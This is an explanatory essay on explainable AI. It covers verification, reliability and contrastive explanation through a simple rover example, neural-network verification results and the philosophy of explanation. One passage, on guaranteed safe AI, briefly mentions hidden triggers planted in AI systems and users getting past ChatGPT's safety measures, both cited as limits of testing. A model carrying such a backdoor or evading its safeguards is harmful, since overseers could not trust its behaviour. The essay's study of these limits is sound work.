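# Verification, explanation and reliability in explainable AI: causal checking and contrastive explanation

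## Three questions to ask of an AI system

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who build, use or oversee them. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traces an earlier burst of work to the expert systems of more than three decades before, and attributes the renewed interest to evidence that people were not adopting AI systems, partly because they did not trust them. People who ask for explainable AI may want answers to any of three different questions: whether the system works as intended, why it chose one action rather than another, or in which rare or abnormal cases it will fail.

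A small rover travels between two sites. It can take a short slope or a long flat road, and it should not be on the slope when the ground is wet. It carries a battery and a sensor that reports the ground as dry or wet. Its whole decision rule is three lines long:

1. If the battery is below 10%, wait.
2. Otherwise, if the sensor reads dry and the battery is below 40%, take the short slope.
3. Otherwise, take the long flat road.

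On one trip the battery is at 25%, the sensor reads dry, and the rover takes the slope.

Is the rover certain never to take the slope when it should not? This is a question of verification, which means checking that a system satisfies a stated requirement. Even a thousand good trips cannot answer it, since the next may bring a combination of conditions that none of them contained. The evidence has to cover every possible run, and this rule is small enough to check them all. In whole percentages the battery has 101 levels and the sensor has two readings, which makes 202 combinations. The rover waits in 20 of them, takes the slope in 30 (battery from 10% to 39%, sensor dry) and takes the flat road in the remaining 152. It never takes the slope on a wet reading. If the sensor can be wrong, however, the true state of the ground has to be included too, which makes 404 combinations. In 30 of those,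 the rover is on a wet slope with a sensor that reads dry. The rover therefore meets a requirement never to take the slope on a wet reading, but fails a requirement never to take it on wet ground. A proof always holds relative to a written specification like one of these.

A single run is enough to answer "Why did the rover take the slope rather than the flat road?", provided that someone compares it with an alternative. The rover would have taken the flat road if the reading had been wet with the battery still at 25%, or if the battery had been at 60% with the reading still dry. The dry reading and the low battery therefore both made a difference. That the battery was above 10% doesn't help answer this question, because at 5% the rover would have waited instead of taking the flat road. It would help answer "Why did the rover take the slope rather than wait?" Miller surveyed over 250 social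 science publications on explanation and reports that people generally want to know why P happened instead of some Q, even when they mention only P. P is called the fact and Q the foil. A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between them, though philosophers disagree about exactly what it has to cite.

How often will the sensor read dry on wet ground? This is a question of reliability, meaning how often a system does what it should under given conditions of use. Nobody can answer it from the three lines alone, because the answer depends on how often each condition occurs. Someone has to take the rover out many times, in fog and frost and with dust on the sensor, and compare each reading with an independent check of the ground. If the failure is rare, it may take a great many trips to see it even once. The answer can also change when the rule doesn't. The rover will seldom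 meet wet ground in a desert, whereas in a rainy valley the same sensor has many more chances to be wrong. Moving the rover to either place changes neither the count of 202 combinations nor the explanation of the one trip.

### Basic vocabulary

Unlike most AI systems, the rover follows a rule that anyone can read. In machine learning, a *model* is whatever turns inputs into outputs. The rover's model takes a battery level and a sensor reading and outputs an action. An engineer can write a model by hand, as here, but more often a training procedure adjusts it on examples until its outputs are good enough. A *neural network* is a trained model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. A network could learn to drive the rover exactly as the three lines do, but an engineer who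 inspected it would not find the 40% threshold written down anywhere.

This difference is much of the reason the field exists in its present form. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals issued by the US Department of Defense's research agency, contrasts neural networks and other learned models with early AI systems. The early systems reasoned over symbols that people could more or less read, and they could produce a trace of their steps as the basis for an explanation. But they were expensive to build and brittle in the real world. Models that learn their own internal representations work better but are harder to explain.

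Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a model's functionality, the general logic by which it turns inputs into outputs, from its behaviour, the particular outputs that people see. A person can sometimes explain a single output by identifying an influential input, without tracing every weight or understanding the whole network.

For the rover, a *cause* can be defined roughly as something that made a difference to what happened. (This definition can fail when a second cause would have brought about the same outcome.) A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the sensor had read wet, the rover would have taken the flat road". In AI, a counterfactual explanation usually cites a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial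 Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a passenger who would have caught the train by reaching the platform 15 minutes earlier. If the rover's battery is at 25% and the sensor still reads dry, the smallest change in battery level that leads to the flat road is an increase of 15 percentage points, to 40%. As Phillips and colleagues point out, such an explanation need not reveal anything about how the system works inside.

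An *intervention* sets something to a chosen value from outside to see what changes. An engineer who feeds the rover a wet reading while it stands on dry ground is intervening. Looking up past trips on which the sensor read wet is different, because those days may also have been cold, with a weaker battery, and the records alone would not show which of the two affected the rover's route. Engineers can intervene on learned systems too. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a team led by the company Charles River Analytics that probes how a trained system represents user-defined concepts, then runs experiments that systematically include or remove those concepts. From the results the team builds a *causal model*, which here means a description of what depends on what.

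Here, "causal checking" means testing whether a stated cause made the difference, either by intervention or by a search over possible runs. The phrase has no single established meaning. Suppose the rover's display shows the message "took the slope because it is shorter". That may well be why the designers wrote the second line as they did, but length appears nowhere in the rover's rule. If the slope were twice as long as the road, with the battery still at 25% and the sensor still dry, the rover would still take the slope. The message therefore fails the check, whereas "because the sensor read dry" passes it. The similarly named "causality checking" is a narrower technique that computes the causes of a violated requirement. It builds on model checking, an automated search through a system's possible runs.

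### Where similar lists occur

Several public bodies have drawn up lists of what an explainable system should offer. The best known is probably the set of user questions behind DARPA's XAI programme, which ran from 2017. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a presentation to prospective bidders, gives six questions addressed to the system. Two are about a single decision ("Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?"), two are about the system's general performance ("When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?"), and the others are about when to trust the system and how to correct its errors.

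Phillips and colleagues wrote their four principles for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A system that meets them gives evidence or reasons for its outputs (*explanation*), in a form the intended audience understands (*meaningful*), and those reasons correctly reflect how it produced the output (*explanation accuracy*). It also operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in the output is high enough (*knowledge limits*).

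In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, worked with the Alan Turing Institute on guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Each has a process-based side, about how the organisation designed and ran the system, and an outcome-based side, about a single decision. The guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*. The ICO promised a statutory code that would cover transparency and explainability in *Our plan of action*, and ICO (2026) still listed an AI code of practice among its work for 2026/27. That work passed to the Information Commission when it took over the ICO's functions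 on 30 September 2026, according to the culture department's notice *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026).

All three lists separate the reasons for a decision from the quality of the system's decisions. Phillips and colleagues are especially clear that explanation accuracy is distinct from decision accuracy. A rover could take the right route and display the wrong reason, or the reverse. In all three lists, an explanation is also meant for somebody. DARPA had in mind an end user who depends on the system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to pursue. The ICO had in mind the person affected by a decision, along with staff and auditors. Phillips and colleagues leave the audience open and expect a developer and an end user to want different explanations.

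They differ in how they treat contrast, and only DARPA's list has a separate question about the alternative. Phillips and colleagues mention evidence that people can find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not, and they treat counterfactual explanations as one approach in the literature. The British guidance puts the "why?" of a decision under the rationale type of explanation but discusses counterfactuals under other types. Under fairness, an organisation might show whether a similar person of another ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision, and under impact, how a change in someone's behaviour would have led to a better result. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it would have to put the answer together from several of the ICO's types.

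The lists differ about who should know when a system will fail. DARPA wanted the user to be able to say "I know when you fail", so Gunning's evaluation plan tests the user's mental model, including whether the person can predict what the system will do. Under the principle of knowledge limits, the system should recognise a case it cannot handle and decline to answer. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies bird species. Someone may give it a picture of an apple, which is outside its domain, or a picture of a bird too blurred for a confident answer. The rover has no such safeguard. Its rule returns an action for every combination of inputs, and even if it had a confidence threshold, a sensor that reads dry with high confidence on wet ground would not trigger it. Under the British guidance, the organisation has to know, and to report how it measured and tested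 the system's performance. The question "When do you fail?" calls for a description of conditions, and knowledge limits call for a warning in the individual case, whereas the sensor's failure rate is a number for a whole population of trips. The closest match to that rate is what the ICO calls accuracy, the proportion of examples for which a model gives a correct output.

The lists differ most on verification. None of DARPA's six questions is about whether a system meets a stated requirement. Phillips and colleagues note that a regulator may want to know this, but they place verification in NIST's wider work on AI, outside the four principles, and treat reliability as separate from explainability. The ICO includes formal verification in explanation under two headings. Under rationale, it is part of the reasoning behind an outcome. Under safety and performance, mathematical proof that a program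 meets its encoded requirements counts as evidence of *reliability*. An engineer who talks about the rover's reliability probably means the sensor's record on wet ground, which a proof about the three lines would not supply.

Mittelstadt divides the field another way. Interpretability covers how a model functions and how it produced a given output. Transparency covers how people designed, tested and governed the system, and traceability covers what records an investigator would need. In this scheme, the explanation of the rover's one trip falls under interpretability, while a report on how its makers checked the rule falls under transparency. Mittelstadt adds that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of "explanation", "interpretability" or "transparency", so the same word may well mean different things in two documents.

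## Checking that a system works as intended

The rover's rule meets the requirement "never take the slope on a wet reading" but can still put the rover on a wet slope, which its makers intend it to avoid. Verification only checks the rule against the written requirement, so rechecking the proof would not reveal this problem. *Validation* checks whether the requirement matches what the makers intend. A mismatch between what people specify and what they intend is usually called the *specification gap*.

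The gap between meeting a specification and working as intended can have serious consequences. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) explains that the moon had risen and was reflecting radar signals back to earth, which the system's designers had not foreseen. Nobody launched a counter-attack, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. A proof that the program met its specification would probably not have helped, because the same designers would have left the moon out of the specification too.

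Smith also asks whose intention counts. The people may want peace, the President may take that to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department may take that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. The program can do what the technician intended without doing what anyone further up the chain intended.

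### Searching every run

Model checking automates the kind of count used for the rover's 202 combinations and extends it to systems that change over time. The engineer supplies a property that every run should have and a model of the system, which consists of states and the steps between them. The model checker starts from the initial states and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. If a run breaks the property, it outputs that run as a *counterexample*.

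Suppose the rover starts at one site with a full battery and makes repeated trips. The slope uses 5 percentage points of battery and the flat road uses 10, and the battery does not recharge. The ground and the sensor reading can change in any way between trips. Two sites, 101 battery levels, two ground conditions and two readings make 808 states, but the rover can reach only 76 of them from its starting point. The property "never on the slope when the ground is wet" fails. In the shortest counterexample, the rover takes the flat road seven times, which brings the battery down to 30%. The sensor then reads dry on wet ground, and the rover takes the slope.

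A second property, "the rover always sets out again eventually", also fails. After the same seven trips, three more with wet readings empty the battery, and the first line of the rule then keeps the rover waiting forever. Someone still has to decide whether to change the rule or the model. The rule may need a line that sends the rover to a charger, or the model may be wrong because the real rover has a solar panel.

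*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes counterexamples as a major advantage of model checking over proof by deduction. When a property holds, some tools produce a certificate that a separate program can check. Baier and colleagues add that a counterexample or certificate shows whether a system meets its specification but gives little understanding of why. Finding which step in a counterexample caused the failure is a separate task.

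A pass can mislead too. Suppose the rover's makers add the requirement "whenever the rover takes the slope on a wet reading, it sounds an alarm". The rover has no alarm, but the model checker reports that the requirement holds, only because the rover never takes the slope on a wet reading. This is called a *vacuous* pass. To detect one, an engineer can replace part of the property with something that is always false and run the check again. Here, "whenever the rover takes the slope on a wet reading, 1 equals 2" also holds, which shows that the original result didn't depend on the alarm.

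Vacuous passes are common in practice. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites IBM engineers who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

A *coverage* check changes the system instead of the property. If someone mistypes the 40% in the rover's second line as 90%, the rover will take the slope far more often, but it will still never do so on a wet reading. The requirement therefore doesn't cover the threshold, and the proof gives no assurance that 40% is right.

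### Neural networks

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so there are far too many possible images to check one at a time. Neural network verification therefore checks whole regions of inputs. The engineer specifies a region and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier must show that no input in the region gives a forbidden output. For an image classifier, the region is often every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the forbidden outputs are all the wrong labels.

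A network with two inputs is enough to show how this works. Let x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

ReLU, a very common operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The requirement is that y is at most 1.5.

The method that takes the least computation passes intervals through the network. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the same goes for x2 − x1. Adding the two upper bounds shows only that y is at most 2, which does not prove the requirement. The two differences can't both be positive, but the intervals don't capture this. We can account for it by splitting the region according to which input is larger. Where x1 is at least as large as x2, the second term is 0 and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 1. Where x2 is larger, the first term is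 0 and y equals x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so y is never more than 1 and the requirement holds.

Interval bounds are *sound*, because anything they prove is true, but *incomplete*, because they can fail to prove something true, as they did here. A *complete* method will always find either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. If the requirement were that y is at most 0.9, a complete method would find a counterexample such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y is 1.

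Splitting can produce too many cases to check. One split was enough here because the larger input determines the state of both ReLUs. In general, every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative within the region may need its own split, and n of them can give 2ⁿ cases. That is about a million cases for 20 ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Verifiers therefore use *branch and bound*. They compute bounds first, split the region only if the bounds are inconclusive, and stop examining each part as soon as its bounds are conclusive.

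Better bounds mean fewer splits. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the requirement without any split. It works because the linear bounds still contain x1 and x2, which cancel, whereas the intervals contain only numbers. Linear bounds can be too loose as well, especially after many layers. The best verifiers combine them with branch and bound and run both on graphics processors, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

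This annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs the verifiers on the same tasks with time limits. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The winner's results on a few sets of tasks show how unevenly the difficulty is spread:

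| Networks | Parameters in the largest | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign recognition | 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
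| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of these allowed changes to only one pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and the people who set their tasks had removed any that a simple method could prove. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The kind of operation, the size of the input region and the way the network was trained all matter.

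SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, so its results suggest how much splitting adds. For a set of malware detectors, it proved 120 properties, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each, it proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

Splitting doesn't always finish in time, even on networks trained to make proofs easier. Before the competition, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and 2,994 remained unsettled. For one network, 14% of the questions remained unsettled. A timeout gives no reason to think the network is either safe or unsafe.

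Verifiers, like other programs, can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as wrong, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, far more than any other tool. But the people who set those tasks had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the set is a poor test of whether a tool "proves" false claims. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets of tasks. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check.

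The sentence classifiers also show the specification gap. The aim is for a chatbot to recognise, for instance, when someone asks whether it is human, however they phrase the question. A separate language model turns a sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space, and the specification requires the small classifier to give the same label to every point in the smallest box that contains them. The classifier fails for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box may not correspond to any sentence that a person would write. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, so a proof can leave out a question that somebody actually asks.

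Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies output checks to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, within very small regions around particular inputs. Its guarantees are weaker than those of a sound verifier because they depend on a safety multiplier that the researchers tested by sampling. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 removed every false guarantee they could find in 450 cases, but also lowered the headline rate of successful checks from 54% to 40%.

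### Fetzer's argument

Even a correct verifier analyzes something slightly different from the network that runs. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues report that whether an input very close to the boundary of a requirement counts as a counterexample can depend on the order in which the software does its arithmetic. They used one fixed version of the software so that others could repeat the results, but acknowledge that this does not settle which answer is right in such cases.

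The philosopher James Fetzer raised a much more general version of this worry decades earlier, in *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988). He argued that the idea of proving programs correct depends on an ambiguity. An algorithm is a logical structure, and a proof can establish what follows from it. A running program is part of a physical causal process, which people can learn about only from experience, and experience never gives certainty. He concluded that a proof covers only the algorithm, and that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

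Fetzer's article provoked many angry letters. Barwise (1989), a mathematician, discusses the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He traces the ambition Fetzer was attacking to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. A reader pointed out that Barwise had left out Hoare's qualification, "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the claim was still ambiguous with the qualification, since an environment can be either a physical machine or a mathematical model of one.

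Some critics replied that the gap between program and machine is real but small. Bevier, Smith and Young, whose letter Barwise quotes, pointed out that a physical logic gate behaves very nearly like the corresponding mathematical function. They argued that if this is not good enough, no mathematical model can be useful in any physical science. They saw the aim of verification as accurate prediction, not mathematical certainty. Dobson and Randell, whom the journal invited to comment, argued that supporters of verification had oversold it and that Fetzer had treated proofs as if they had to explain why a program works. They said proofs only give evidence that a program works, by ruling out certain kinds of error.

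*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives a much shorter reply to the claim that verification is impossible. Verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a single step of logic proves that any program meets it, including one that runs on real hardware. This refutes the claim as stated. But a specification that rules nothing out can't be used to predict how the machine will behave, so the reply doesn't resolve Fetzer's concern about performance.

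Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) whose functions engineers have fully verified. Its developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, and timing. They also test verified code to check that it offers the interface they intended, which is a form of validation. Paulson adds that the evidence suggests people don't find bugs in the verified code itself.

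Testing alone can't show that a system works as intended either. A motorist who has driven a car for a short while can judge fairly well how it will handle a steep hill, but Paulson compares a program to a car that drives well yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

Barwise concedes Fetzer's point about certainty but rejects the conclusion that verification is pointless. Engineers build computers to match a mathematical model, so the fit is usually good, and a proof about the model is good evidence about the machine. The fit between a program and its surroundings is much less secure. Barwise therefore distinguishes *program correctness*, where a program carries out the intended algorithm, from *computer system correctness*, where the whole system does its job in the world. A proof of system correctness would need a model of the environment and of the users, including what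 they believe and want. The rover's memory, for example, could corrupt a wet reading into a dry one, and no proof about the three lines rules this out, but a dusty sensor seems a likelier reason for the rover to end up on a wet slope.

### Proofs relative to a model of the world

One response is to include a model of the system's surroundings in the proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems whose failure could be very harmful should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would need three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the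 probability of harm.

Their main argument for this approach is that tests cannot give enough assurance. A team that searches for failures may miss serious ones, and somebody could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Drawing conclusions from tests also means assuming that the system will be used in conditions similar to those of the test.

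The rover's world model might include the assumptions that the ground is wet on at most one trip in ten and that the sensor misreads wet ground at most one time in a hundred. It follows that the rover takes the slope on wet ground on at most one trip in a thousand, whatever its battery level. This deduction is easy, but the two numbers have to come from observation. If someone moves the rover to a rainier valley, the assumptions will no longer match its surroundings, even though the deduction is still valid.

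One objection is that for most AI systems nobody can supply the world model or the specification. Smith and Barwise gave the reasons in the 1980s, writing about software in general. A model has to leave things out to be usable, but actions take place in the real world, which includes everything the model omits. Smith observes that logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but none of how the model relates to the world. Barwise expected a model of human users to be far harder to build than a model of a computer or even of the solar system.

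Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They say it is difficult to write a specification that doesn't differ substantially from what its writers intended, and that "harm" is not easy to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications. They also want the world model to be conservative where feasible, meaning it should allow for more possibilities than will actually occur.

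Using a conservative model limits what a system can do, even in the case of the rover. If the sensor in the model can be wrong at any time, the only rule that provably keeps the rover off wet slopes is one that never uses the slope. With the battery use assumed earlier, this is a small loss, since the rover would make ten trips on a full charge instead of up to twelve. But a conservative model of everything that people might do with a chatbot's answers would have to include so many possibilities that perhaps the chatbot could be proved safe only if it said almost nothing. The objection is therefore much stronger for general-purpose systems than for machines with a narrow task and well-understood physics.

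Recent work has mostly improved the verifier. *VNN-COMP 2026* is one example, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) is about using language models to prove theorems about seL4. Specifications have also improved a little, because the competition's new specification language can express requirements that relate several networks to one another, which the old one could not. But a more expressive language does not help an engineer who has overlooked something the specification should cover.

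A few of the competition's tasks do include a small world model. In one set, the verifier has to check whether a controller will keep a system safe starting from any state in a bounded region, given the equations for how the system moves. The systems have two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 tasks, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Another set concerns the stability of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 of these tasks, 68 of them with proofs. The world model here is a small neural network trained to approximate how a quadrotor moves in two dimensions. The proofs apply to that approximation, and only flight tests can show how closely a real quadrotor follows it.

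## What is asked by "why this rather than that?"

In a well-known story, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than making an honest living. Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than, say, corner shops. (The story is apocryphal, according to Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a blog post. In other versions a reporter or a jailer asks the question.)

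An engineer proving something about a system has to write down what the proof should show, but people who ask why something happened often leave out the "rather than that" part of the question, so a true answer can miss what they wanted to know. Fred Dretske drew philosophers' attention to contrastive statements in 1972. Van Fraassen applied the idea to explanation in *Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), and Alan Garfinkel did the same in 1981, using the version of the Sutton story with the priest.

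Sometimes a speaker indicates the alternative only by stressing a word. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis asks why he *flew* to Brisbane on his last visit, and answers that he had too little time to go by train. He leaves out his reasons for wanting to be in Brisbane, because they would have applied however he travelled.

Van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He divides these questions into three parts. The *topic* is the fact to be explained. The *contrast class* is a set of possibilities that includes the topic, and the question presupposes that only the topic is true. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. If the question is "Why did Adam eat the apple?", the contrast class may contain other things Adam could have done with the apple, other fruits he could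 have eaten, or other people who could have eaten it. "Because he was hungry" explains why he ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but not why he ate it rather than a pear.

The relevance relation matters even when the fact and the foil stay the same. Someone who asks why the rover took the slope rather than the flat road may want to know what made its rule give that output, in which case the dry reading is a good answer. If they want to know what the designers hoped to gain, a good answer is that the slope is shorter. Khalifa notes in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* that Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected to van Fraassen's account in 1987 because it puts no general limit on what the relevance relation can be, so any statement could explain any fact. Other philosophers have tried to say exactly what the right relation is, at least for causal explanations.

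### Three accounts

Smith had syphilis, left it untreated and contracted paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. Jones had neither disease. Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis because only Smith had untreated syphilis. Philosophers call this a *compatible* contrast, since both men could have contracted paresis. A contrast is *incompatible* if the fact rules out the foil, as when the rover takes the slope rather than the flat road.

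The simplest account assumes that the fact always rules out the foil, as the words "rather than" suggest. To explain why P rather than Q, one explains P and then points out that, since P happened, Q could not have. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton calls this the exclusion model and associates it with Dennis Temple. The model doesn't work for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting ill too.

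The exclusion model also fails when the fact does rule out the foil. A battery above 10% helps explain why the rover took the slope, but not why it took the slope rather than the flat road. Under the exclusion model, it would explain both, because taking the slope rules out taking the flat road. If the model were correct, whatever explained a fact against one incompatible foil would explain it against all of them.

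Lewis avoids this by asking what would have caused the foil. He visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the other places, so it is the wrong answer. In Lipton's restatement, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. This gives the right result for the rover's battery. A charge above 10% would also have been a cause of the rover taking the flat road, so it doesn't explain why the rover took the slope instead.

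Compatible contrasts show what is wrong with this account. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis would not explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis. Yet it would still meet the condition, because it was a cause of Smith's paresis and would not have been a cause of Jones's. After noticing this, Lipton found the same fault in an incompatible contrast. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the invitation from Monash would not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. But it would still be a cause of his going to Monash, and it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

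One could try to repair the account by requiring the stated cause to be of a kind that would not have led to the foil. This correctly rejects the Monash invitation when both universities invite Lewis, because an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But the requirement rules out too much. Suppose that only Monash invites him and that he never goes anywhere without an invitation. If he had gone to Oxford, an invitation would have been among the causes, so the repaired account rejects the Monash invitation even though it is obviously the right answer here.

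Lipton's own account compares what actually happened in the two cases. He takes the idea from John Stuart Mill's *method of difference*, Mill's version of the controlled experiment. If an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases share every possible cause except one, which is present only where the effect occurs, Mill lets us infer that this factor is a cause of the effect. A researcher who knew nothing about paresis could compare the medical histories of Smith and Jones, find that they differed only in that Smith had had syphilis, and conclude that syphilis causes paresis. Someone who already knows the cause can use the same comparison to explain why only Smith fell ill.

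This gives the *difference condition*. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of not-Q. Here, not-Q is the fact that Jones did not get paresis. Lipton wrote of the "history" of not-Q in 1990 and the "case" of not-Q in 2004. The later word fits Lewis's example better, because the trip to Oxford never happened and so has no history, but it is still a fact about Oxford that it sent no invitation.

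The difference condition also shows how two people can explain the same event differently and both be right. In an example Lipton borrows from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, when it rained. The lack of stored food explains why the famine happened in India rather than in countries with reserves, but it can't explain why it happened in India rather than in Egypt if Egypt had no reserves either.

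The table shows whether each stated cause explains the contrast, followed by the answer that each account gives.

| Stated cause and contrast | Correct answer | Exclusion model | Lewis's account | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis; Jones had none | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith's syphilis; Jones had it too | No | No | Yes | No |
| Invitation from Monash; none from Oxford | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
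| Invitation from Monash; one from Oxford too | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wish to see friends; friends in both places | No | Yes | No | No |
| Drought in India; no drought in other years | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No food reserves in India; none in Egypt | No | No | Yes | No |

The exclusion model gets two of the compatible contrasts right, but only because it can't explain any compatible contrast. The difference condition gets all seven right, but this is weaker evidence for the condition than it seems, since Lipton used most of these cases to build it.

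### Which difference?

Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. People can usually tell which absence matters, but Lipton has no general rule for identifying it. He also doesn't say how broadly to describe the event. A dinner invitation from someone at Oxford would have been an invitation from Oxford, but hardly a counterpart of the one from Monash. Finally, he leaves open whether the corresponding event must only be absent or must also be one that would have caused the foil.

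A harder problem is that there may be only one case to look at. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the mercury fell. Similarly, to say what made the difference in the rover's trip, we have to consider what would have been different earlier if it had taken the flat road. Either a wet reading or a fuller battery would have sent it that way, and the rule doesn't determine which we should imagine.

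Philosophers call this sort of claim a *backward counterfactual*, because it is about what would have been different earlier if a later event had been different. Lewis thought that, on the usual reading of a counterfactual, nothing would have been different until just before the event, when a small "miracle" would have broken the actual laws of nature. Lipton finds this incredible and points out that it also undermines Lewis's own account of contrastive explanation. If Lewis had gone to Oxford, partly to see friends, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets. If everything had been the same until the last moment, there would be no reason to count his wish to see friends, rather than the invitation from Monash, as a cause of his arrival in Oxford.

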